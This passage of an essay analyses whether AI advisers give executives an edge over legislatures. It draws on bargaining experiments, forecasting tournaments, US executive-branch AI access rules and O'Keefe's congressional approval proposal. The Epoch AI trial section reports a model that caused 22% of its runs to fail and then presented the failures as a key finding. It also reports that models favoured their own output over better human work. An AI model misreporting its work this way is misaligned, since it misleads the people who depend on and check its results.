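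In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking and related skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, which put it between closed models released in March and April, while the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

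The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a somewhat shorter lag in its own tests in the summer of 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks against computer networks. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It warns against drawing conclusions from these results about other abilities, which would include political judgement.

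Public benchmarks may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the test questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. A new political problem is more like a private test, because no developer can have trained a model on the answer. Mantell and Stewart also describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, and the best closed models still fell short on open-ended ones such as designing experiments and interpreting results.

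Still, with a lag of a few months, small institutions get very good models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another general index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. It costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the committee's $4,800 batch of scenario runs would cost $1,200.

The open-weight lag hardly matters to an institution that is willing to use a closed model, because it can buy the newest public model on the same day as everyone else. Open weights mainly guarantee a minimum level of capability that no supplier can withdraw. The lag hurts institutions that rely on open weights more in short contests than in long ones. In a dispute that lasts several years, both sides will have had any given level of capability for most of the time, whereas a side that starts a six-week negotiation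 three months behind stays behind until the end.

### Experiments with earlier models

Much of the evidence that AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones comes from workplaces, and from models far less capable than those of 2026. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. The company introduced an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who did not have it yet. During each customer chat, the assistant suggested replies that the worker could use or ignore.

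Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the best workers became only slightly faster and their work got a little worse. The researchers think the assistant learned from past chats how the best workers handled customers, and passed their methods on to everyone else. An AI strategic adviser could similarly pass on the methods of good political strategists to people who have never worked with one.

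Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They asked 453 college-educated professionals to do writing tasks typical of their jobs and gave half of them, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. People who had done badly on an earlier task without ChatGPT gained the most, so the gap between strong and weak writers shrank.

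*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment in Kenya that tested something closer to strategic advice and had the opposite result. The researchers randomly gave 640 small-business owners either a standard business guide or an AI mentor, based on GPT-4, that advised them over WhatsApp. Over five months, the mentor had no average effect on revenue and profits. But it improved performance by 15–20% for owners whose businesses had been doing well and worsened it by 8–10% for those whose businesses had been doing badly. The exact figures differ between versions of the paper, but they imply that the ratio of a strong business's performance to a weak one's grew by a quarter to a third, even though both had the same adviser.

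An exploratory finding in an early version of the paper suggested that the struggling owners had asked the mentor about harder problems, which a better model might have answered better. But business advice also differs from a suggested reply to a customer because the owner has to decide which questions to ask, which suggestions suit the business and how to carry them out. Sharp and colleagues cite the Kenyan study as evidence that what people get out of an agent depends on their own knowledge and how strategically they use the agent.

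### From workers to political rivals

The contest formula gives a rough idea of what these results would mean for the bill. If the committee's staff gained 30% from an adviser, like the less skilled support workers, and the ministry's officials gained nothing, the ministry's chance of winning would fall from 60% to 54%. If the ministry gained 15% and the committee lost 8%, as in the lower Kenyan estimates, the ministry's chance would rise to 65%. The Kenyan result seems the better guide, because negotiating a law is much more like running a business than answering a customer's question. But the committee, though small, isn't necessarily a weak performer in the Kenyan sense, since its five staff may be very good at their jobs. An adviser that did the routine analysis might help them more than it would help the ministry's 200 officials, who already have colleagues to do it.

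None of the experiments measured performance in a contest. When a support worker solves more problems, customers benefit and other workers lose nothing, so everyone's output can rise at once. But only one version of the inspection clause will become law, so if advisers improve both sides' arguments equally, neither side is more likely to win. The ministry can also use its adviser to predict the committee's next proposal and prepare a reply, whereas a customer has no reason to make the support worker fail.

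In these experiments, everyone in a group also had the same tool and still made their own decisions. Sharp and colleagues think it is far from clear that the levelling found among workers would continue if people moved to agents that carry out whole tasks with little human input. Such agents could help struggling users like those in Kenya by making the user's skill matter less. But money could also matter more, because rich users can run more and better agents.

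In politics, however, both sides can sometimes gain. The advisers might find a clause that both sides prefer to their original proposals, such as compulsory inspection of the largest models with a strict deadline for the regulator. The ministry would get predictable timing for companies, and the committee would get its inspections. Power would still affect how the two sides divided the gain, since the side with less to lose from walking away could hold out for a deadline closer to the one it wanted.

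## How much advantage a better adviser gives

Both sides of the argument can accept that the ministry will have a somewhat better adviser than the committee, but they disagree about how much advantage this gives it. Small differences in access become large differences in power if the side with the slightly better adviser nearly always wins. If that side wins only slightly more often, cheap advice from a model a few months old will be enough for most purposes.

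### A formula for contests

The earlier examples used the formula m / (m + c), which is the simplest case of a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock. To isolate the effect of the advisers, give the ministry (A) and the committee (B) equally good staff who put in equal effort, and let q be the quality of each side's adviser. The ministry's chance of winning is then:

q_A^r / (q_A^r + q_B^r)

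The exponent r measures how strongly the quality of advice affects who wins. At r = 0, each side has an even chance however good its adviser is, and at a very high r, the better adviser almost always wins. The exponent would be low for a vote in which most members made up their minds months ago, and high for a drafting contest in which one overlooked loophole decides everything. The formula is only an illustration, because the quality of advice has no agreed unit.

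If the ministry's adviser is 1.5 times as good as the committee's, the ministry wins 60% of the time at r = 1 and about 77% at r = 3. Improving both advisers by the same factor doesn't change these odds, which depend only on the ratio of their quality.

The ratio of the ministry's adviser quality to the committee's depends on how fast advisers improve. If quality doubles every d months and the committee is L months behind, the ratio is 2^(L/d). A three-month lag gives a ratio of about 1.41 when quality doubles every six months, and 2 when it doubles every three. The ratio stays constant over time because both advisers improve at the same rate.

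Advice may also have a ceiling. Suppose the gap between an adviser's quality and that ceiling halves every six months. When the ministry's adviser reaches 90% of the ceiling, the committee's, which is three months behind, is at about 86%, so the ratio is 1.05. A year later it is 1.01. The ratio also shrinks towards 1, though more slowly, if quality rises by a fixed amount each month instead of doubling.

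| Three-month lag | Quality ratio | Ministry wins, r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers near a ceiling | 1.05 | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| Quality doubles every six months | 1.41 | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Quality doubles every three months | 2 | 59% | 67% | 89% |

With steady doubling, the ministry's odds of winning are 2^(rL/d) to 1, where L is the lag and d is the doubling time. An r of 2 with a doubling time of six months therefore gives the same odds as an r of 1 with a doubling time of three months, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from a record of wins and losses. From such a record, one could estimate only how much each month of lag changes the odds.

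These odds are for a single contest. A side that wins 55% of the time has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 independent contests, so a small advantage matters much more to a ministry that negotiates every week than to one that negotiates once a decade. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are an extreme case because an AI can place hundreds of bets a week. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a company founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

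### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

When two AI agents haggle over a price, every dollar one side gains comes from the other. Bargaining experiments therefore resemble a political contest more than the workplace studies do. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and property in a simulation that used real list prices. Only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

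When Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, play both buyer and seller, the buyer got 6.1% off the list price. The discount fell to 3.0% when the much weaker GPT-3.5 was the buyer and rose to 17.4% when it was the seller. The weaker models they matched against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more than it did as buyers and received 7–14% less as sellers.

The older model's disadvantage looks small when measured by price but much larger when measured by profit. GPT-3.5 first appeared in 2022 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. If bargaining skill had doubled every six months, two years would make a ratio of 16, and at r = 1 the older model would get only 6% of whatever was at stake. Paying 2% too much is a far smaller disadvantage than that. But across the whole experiment, most of the other models earned about 9.6 times as much total profit from selling as GPT-3.5 did. Small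 differences in price can have large effects on profit. A dealer who paid $19,000 for a car listed at $20,000 loses the whole profit by giving a 5% discount. Political disputes also tend to be about a small part of the whole. The ministry and the committee agree on most of the bill, so they may be arguing only about a few words in one clause.

Blunders account for some of the difference. GPT-3.5 exceeded its buyer's budget in about 6% of cases, and a small Qwen model in about 12%. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend and then accepted a price above the list price. The newer GPT and DeepSeek models never overpaid in that way, so part of the advantage may disappear once the weakest models in common use stop making such mistakes. Driving a hard bargain could also lose deals. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made the most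 profit.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in an online market, where the agents negotiated without human help. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know that the agents used different models.

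For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

The losing side didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, employees gave the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. One check on growing power is that rivals combine against a frequent winner, but they do so only if they realise they are losing. But colleagues swapping second-hand goods had little reason to look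 closely, while a committee that accepts a bad clause will probably hear about it from the opposition, the press and any company it harms.

Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices. The user mattered much more in the Kenyan experiment, where business owners had to carry out the advice themselves rather than delegate the whole task.

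Even these prices aren't enough to calculate r, because it also depends on the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose, for illustration, that these limits are $10 and $30. The two then have $20 to divide, and a price of $20 splits it evenly. An extra $2.68 raises the seller's share to 63%. If the limits are $15 and $25, the same $2.68 raises it to 77%. If Opus is 1.5 times as good a bargainer as Haiku, r is about 1.4 with the wider range and about 3 with the narrower one.

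### Forecasting against the best humans

There is much better data on AI forecasting than on AI bargaining. Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has run tournaments for bots, which are forecasting systems that run on language models. A typical question is whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a given date. Metaculus then scores a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did.

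The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. It also reported that in July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer edition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville has worked with one of the AI forecasting companies. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

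Results from ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It warned that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, and it admits that its evidence is a small sample of client work.

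A more useful criticism is that the benchmark can reward copying, because on some questions forecasters see the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably did better. If the committee and the ministry can both read a market price for free, an adviser that only matches it gives neither of them an advantage. But few markets will have a price for whether the minister would accept a 30-day deadline for inspections, so the adviser would have to estimate that probability itself.

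Good forecasts have also become cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast about the common cold that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Its answer was 7%, close to the 8.8% from another company's AI and within the 5–10% range from a human superforecaster. A team of superforecasters might previously have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The committee could never have afforded that, but the ministry perhaps could have, so the gap between them has narrowed a great deal on this kind of question.

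Even an old model can be much better than no model. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' tournaments and other research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made participants' forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

### What a newer model or a bigger budget adds

In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt, so differences in their scores came mostly from the models. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, ahead of its successor, GPT-5.2, with 8.6. The older o3 scored 8.5, and DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, scored 7.2. All four margins of error overlap. On this evidence, a committee using a model a few months old would forecast about as well as a ministry with the latest one.

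Over longer periods, newer models do forecast better. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the improvement at about 0.9 points a month, so a three-month lag amounts to about 2.7 points. If the ministry's adviser gave a 60% probability to an event that then happened, an adviser 2.7 points worse would typically have given it about 58%.

The software around a model can matter more than how far the model lags behind the newest one. In an autumn 2025 forecasting tournament, the five best customised bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points, a gain equal to roughly nine months of model progress. Some bots in the top ten took less than 40 hours to build, and hobbyists regularly finished in the top five. A committee with one good programmer could therefore out-forecast a ministry that had a newer model but no special software. This wouldn't work with a very weak model, because better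 prompts alone didn't raise weaker models to the level of frontier models.

Using more inference compute helps a little. In the spring tournament, GPT-5.2 scored 2.2 points more at a high reasoning setting than at its default setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.7 points more. The margins of error overlap again, but if the gains are real, they equal two to three months of progress. A side with an older model could make up a short lag by having the model reason for longer. Prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, though their makers may also have been better in other ways.

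Further spending soon stopped helping. The best single bot of spring 2026 scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Adding copies of one good bot wouldn't lower the average quality, but the copies would share its mistakes. Money is also hardly an obstacle. The 15 best prize-winners of autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 a question, so the committee could ask a thousand questions for $1,400.

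Information seems to matter much more than repeated runs. In one live test described in the review, removing a system's ability to search made its error score 3.6 times as large. Those searches covered public sources, and the tournaments give no bot access to a ministry's correspondence, so the results don't measure the value of private data, but they suggest it could be high. If a company has told the minister in a private letter that it will accept compulsory inspection, an adviser with access to that letter will forecast the company's behaviour better than a thousand runs of an adviser without it. Forethought also expects people with privileged access to such information to have a big advantage.

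Newer models make a much larger difference to programming than to forecasting. The pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the models were four months apart, that would fit a doubling of the speed-up every five months or slightly less. However, the task had an exact measure of success, which a negotiating strategy lacks.

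### Work that advisers still do badly

Besides forecasting, an adviser has to decide which questions are worth asking, notice what matters in the answers and turn them into a plan. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics and so comes closer to these tasks than forecasting does. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average in October.

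Work that meets 65% of the requirements still fails, because a person has to find and correct the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A scenario planner that made the same kind of mistake might tell the committee that companies refuse to negotiate, when the simulation had cut them off before they could reply. The committee has five staff, so it is less likely than the ministry to catch the error.

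Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious fault in a system that has to criticise its user's plan or choose between several.

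Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general benchmark index. Two institutions could therefore buy models that seem equally capable and get advice of quite different quality.

An improvement from 65% to 82% may change little if a person still has to check everything, whereas a small further improvement may remove the need for the person. This has already happened with basic chart-making, which Epoch AI dropped from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. If a new model could draft legally sound amendments without supervision, a side that got it three months early could produce hundreds in a night during that time, while the other side still had to check each one by hand. A short lag would therefore matter very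 little most of the time, but a great deal just after a model became reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### Plausible values for politics

These results suggest that a three-month lag would matter much more if strategy improved as fast as programming than if it improved as fast as forecasting. At forecasting's rate of 0.9 points a month, the lag gives a ratio of 1.03 between the probabilities that two advisers assign to what actually happens. Even at r = 3, the better-advised side would win only 52% of the time. If strategy improved as fast as programming did in METR's pilot, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio would be about 1.56. The better-advised side would then win 61% of the time at r = 1 and 79% at r = 3.

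Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, give a reason to expect the slower path. They think political events involve so much unavoidable chance that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone can, so AI won't do much better. They also expect AI to be not much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Bots have caught up with the best human forecasters, but this doesn't settle the matter, because we would see the same result in 2026 whether the ceiling is near the human level or AI is still improving rapidly. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within two years.

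But an adviser can be useful without predicting events better than people do. It could find a clause that satisfies both sides, or a procedural rule that everyone else has forgotten. Such searches are more like programming or mathematics, where progress shows little sign of slowing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes fast progress in the skills that AI research needs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index in November, above the earlier trend. If AI research sped up as much as it does in Davidson's scenario, a three-month lag would equal more than two years of progress at the old rate. If quality doubled every six months at that old rate, the quality ratio would be about 24, and the better side would win 96% of the time even at r = 1. The weaker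 side would then be protected only if there were a limit to how useful advice can be, or if advice counted for little in the contest.

For a single political contest, an r of 1 or less seems the most reasonable guess. Chance and legal authority decide a lot, and people often ignore good advice. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, which its author supports. They answered 1% and 2.2%, but the author kept hoping for a treaty. A minister may respond to an unwelcome forecast in the same way. An r between 1 and 3 is more plausible when both sides need an agreement and let AI agents settle the details, as Anthropic's employees did. It would be higher still in something like a prediction market, where the better side can act on every small advantage and nobody has a veto.

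These are guesses because none of the experiments measured political strategy. Zhu et al. and Anthropic measured prices, Metaculus measured predictions about events that the forecasters couldn't influence, and METR and Epoch AI measured technical and research work. Most of the forecasting questions also had answers within a few months, whereas a leader's struggle with a legislature can last for years. Forethought notes that past cases help least with some of the most important questions.

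To measure this advantage directly, researchers could have pairs of experienced legislative staff negotiate the same bill, randomly give each side a stronger or weaker adviser, and compare the final texts with goals each side wrote down in advance. Varying the gap between the advisers would show how much worse a side does when its adviser is a month behind. Letting one side reject the bill would show how much a veto reduces the better adviser's advantage.

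## Executives and legislatures

In the United States, Congress has a smaller staff than the executive branch but can, in practice, reject the bills the executive wants. Every federal law has to pass Congress, and a president can stay in office without a majority there, so the two branches often oppose each other openly. Congress also writes its own laws, whereas civil servants draft more of the laws in parliamentary systems. Congress therefore needs independent advice more than most legislatures do.

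The executive still has several advantages in using AI, including a single chain of command. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Nobody can give Congress such an instruction, because its 535 members run their own offices.

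The executive can also spend more. A federal technology fund gave the State Department $18.2 million to use generative AI in diplomacy, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings. That is over three times what the Library of Congress asked for in 2026 to build its own AI platform. The executive's control over who else may see its classified data may matter even more, because an adviser's forecasts are much better when it can search the relevant documents. The executive also buys the systems. One agency negotiates software prices for the others, and an administration can set conditions for suppliers or try to exclude them, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

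### Early access under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed a cybersecurity order that lets AI companies give the federal government early access to their newest models. The latest models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Trump wanted government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) does not mention using the models for political strategy.

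Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models have strong enough hacking skills to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates.

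Officials who test a model's hacking abilities could also ask it how to get a bill through the Senate. Whether they may depends on the conditions attached to their access. The order calls for limits on use and disclosure but leaves the details to a framework that the administration has kept secret. The order gives Congress no comparable access. It tells officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it doesn't mention Congress or the courts.

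The administration began controlling access before the framework existed. Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. The senators accepted that there may have been real security concerns, but they asked which standards and legal powers such decisions were based on and which officials made them. They also insisted that an executive using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed.

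OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. The administration had approved a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank argues that a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory in practice once companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. In its hypothetical example, the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. But the order describes early access for partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect infrastructure. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme that had no basis in law. However, a company would have to sue first, and one that needs the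 government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished its AI model evaluation framework on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies the next day, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be.

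In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Trump to publish the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for its release under freedom of information law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The framework was still secret on October 13, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In November, PBS News carried a report, *AP sources* (2026), that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, an independent division, were reporting informally to a White House office.

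The head start probably gives little advantage in a political contest. Suppose the government had used its full 30 days of access before OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6, and Congress had to wait another 12 days for the broad launch. If the quality of advice doubles every six months, a 42-day lead lets the better-advised side win 54% of the time at r = 1 and 62% at r = 3. If strategy improves only as fast as forecasting has, that side wins 51% of the time even at r = 3. The lead would matter more if the government persuaded companies to hold models back for longer. Until then, private information and staff probably give the executive a larger advantage than early access does.

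### How much the agencies use AI

Brookings studied the lists of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the increase. Large agencies (more than 15,000 employees) accounted for 76% of the total. They reported an average of 211 uses each, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. An agency with 500 staff may therefore be closer to a congressional committee than to the Department of Homeland Security in how much it uses AI.

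Most of these uses have little to do with political strategy. Many streamline office work, and others help to process benefits, provide medical services or enforce the law. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Agencies also lack staff who understand AI. Since 2016, fewer than 3% of federal job listings for technical staff have mentioned AI skills, and since the start of 2025 agencies have advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly require them. Budgeting begins a year and a half before the financial year, so agencies have to guess what models will be able to do long before they can buy them. These constraints reduce the executive's capacity to use advice, however good its models are.

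But the lists leave out the places where strategic advisers would matter most. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can omit national security uses. A change in the reporting rules may also hide advisers. In 2024, agencies had to give extra information about systems that could affect people's rights or safety and that controlled or "significantly influenced" outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed this to systems whose output is the "principal basis" for an outcome. An official who consults an adviser and then makes up their own mind can say that the adviser wasn't the principal basis, even if it changed the decision. Agencies have removed the high-risk label from 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the reason they gave was that the system's output wasn't the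 principal basis for an outcome.

Even where the stricter rules apply, agencies often don't fully comply. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks.

### What Congress has

Members of Congress and their staff can use good commercial models, but the rules vary by chamber and office. Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, interviewed Aubrey Wilson, a former House staffer who now trains congressional offices in AI at the non-profit POPVOX Foundation. In June 2026, the House allowed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, while the Senate allowed all of these except Claude. Each member sets a policy for their own office. Some offices have fully adopted the tools, and others have banned them.

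The chambers' IT departments have provided little training, and Wilson still meets staff who have never written a prompt. Popular uses include explaining complicated policies in plain language, translating information for constituents and inventing acronyms for bills. These tasks are much simpler than simulating a negotiation with the White House. The main obstacle is that staff are too busy to learn a new tool. This suggests that Congress could improve quickly by teaching staff to use the models they already have.

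A shared system would help the smaller offices most. In March 2026, the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform to analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service and help organise the library's collections. The acting librarian, Robert Newlen, warned that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress" (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*, 2026).

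Congress used to have its own experts on new technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and closed it in the 1990s, as the Republican leader Newt Gingrich pushed for smaller government. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million.

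The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, took over part of this work in 2019. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Where Congress lacks experts of its own, it relies on company briefings and lobbyists.

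Germany's parliament kept its equivalent of the OTA, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. That was unusually early, so a permanent office can help a legislature respond to a new technology. The early study doesn't show that the legislature gained power, though. In a parliamentary system, the majority usually supports the government, so the opposition may be the only group that wants to use the experts' work against a minister.

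### O'Keefe's approval requirement

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive begins its riskiest uses of AI. It compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. The Senate doesn't need to examine every federal employee, because one junior official can do only limited harm. But if a single AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. The system would also replace many of the people who might refuse an unlawful order.

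Congress could instead write general rules for government AI. O'Keefe supports some, but he thinks no set of rules can settle every choice developers make, and that a capable AI system would be good at finding loopholes. Judging a particular system is much easier, just as senators judge a nominee's record and character without first defining good character in law.

Under O'Keefe's scheme, Congress would start by defining a set of "Protected Use Cases" and banning AI in them by default. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments as candidates. For example, an AI system could combine purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find thousands of unnoticed crimes, and a malicious government could then prosecute only its opponents.

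To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a technical description, test results, the planned safeguards and a list of who may operate it. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would approve the system by ordinary law. The law could expire after a fixed period, or become void if an agency ignored a safeguard. Narrow AI systems would be exempt, and agencies could develop and test any system without this approval. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face penalties.

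O'Keefe also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO. It would have some shared non-partisan staff, plus separate majority and minority staff so that each party had experts it trusted. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have strong protection. Staff with security clearance could examine classified systems on secure computers. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on executive bodies such as the Commerce Department's testing centre. The November report about the centre's staff supports that caution.

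O'Keefe considers the objections that Congress, being unpopular and gridlocked, may judge complicated technology poorly, and that its approval process could damage state capacity, the government's ability to get things done, by keeping useful systems out of agencies that need them. He replies that an AI transformation of the executive without stronger oversight would probably be disastrous. He also cites precedents for detailed control. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress still takes part in major defence purchases. His exemptions would leave many agencies free to use AI as they do now, and an approval could allow routine changes such as security updates. But he admits that even a new research office is "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

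O'Keefe answers the worry about state capacity better than the worry about gridlock, because showing that oversight is necessary doesn't show that Congress will do it well. At present, an agency can usually go ahead if Congress does nothing. Under O'Keefe's default ban it would have to stop, which would at least give the president a strong reason to share information and compromise. But an unrelated dispute might hold up a good fraud-detection system for years. To create the ban, Congress would also need either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

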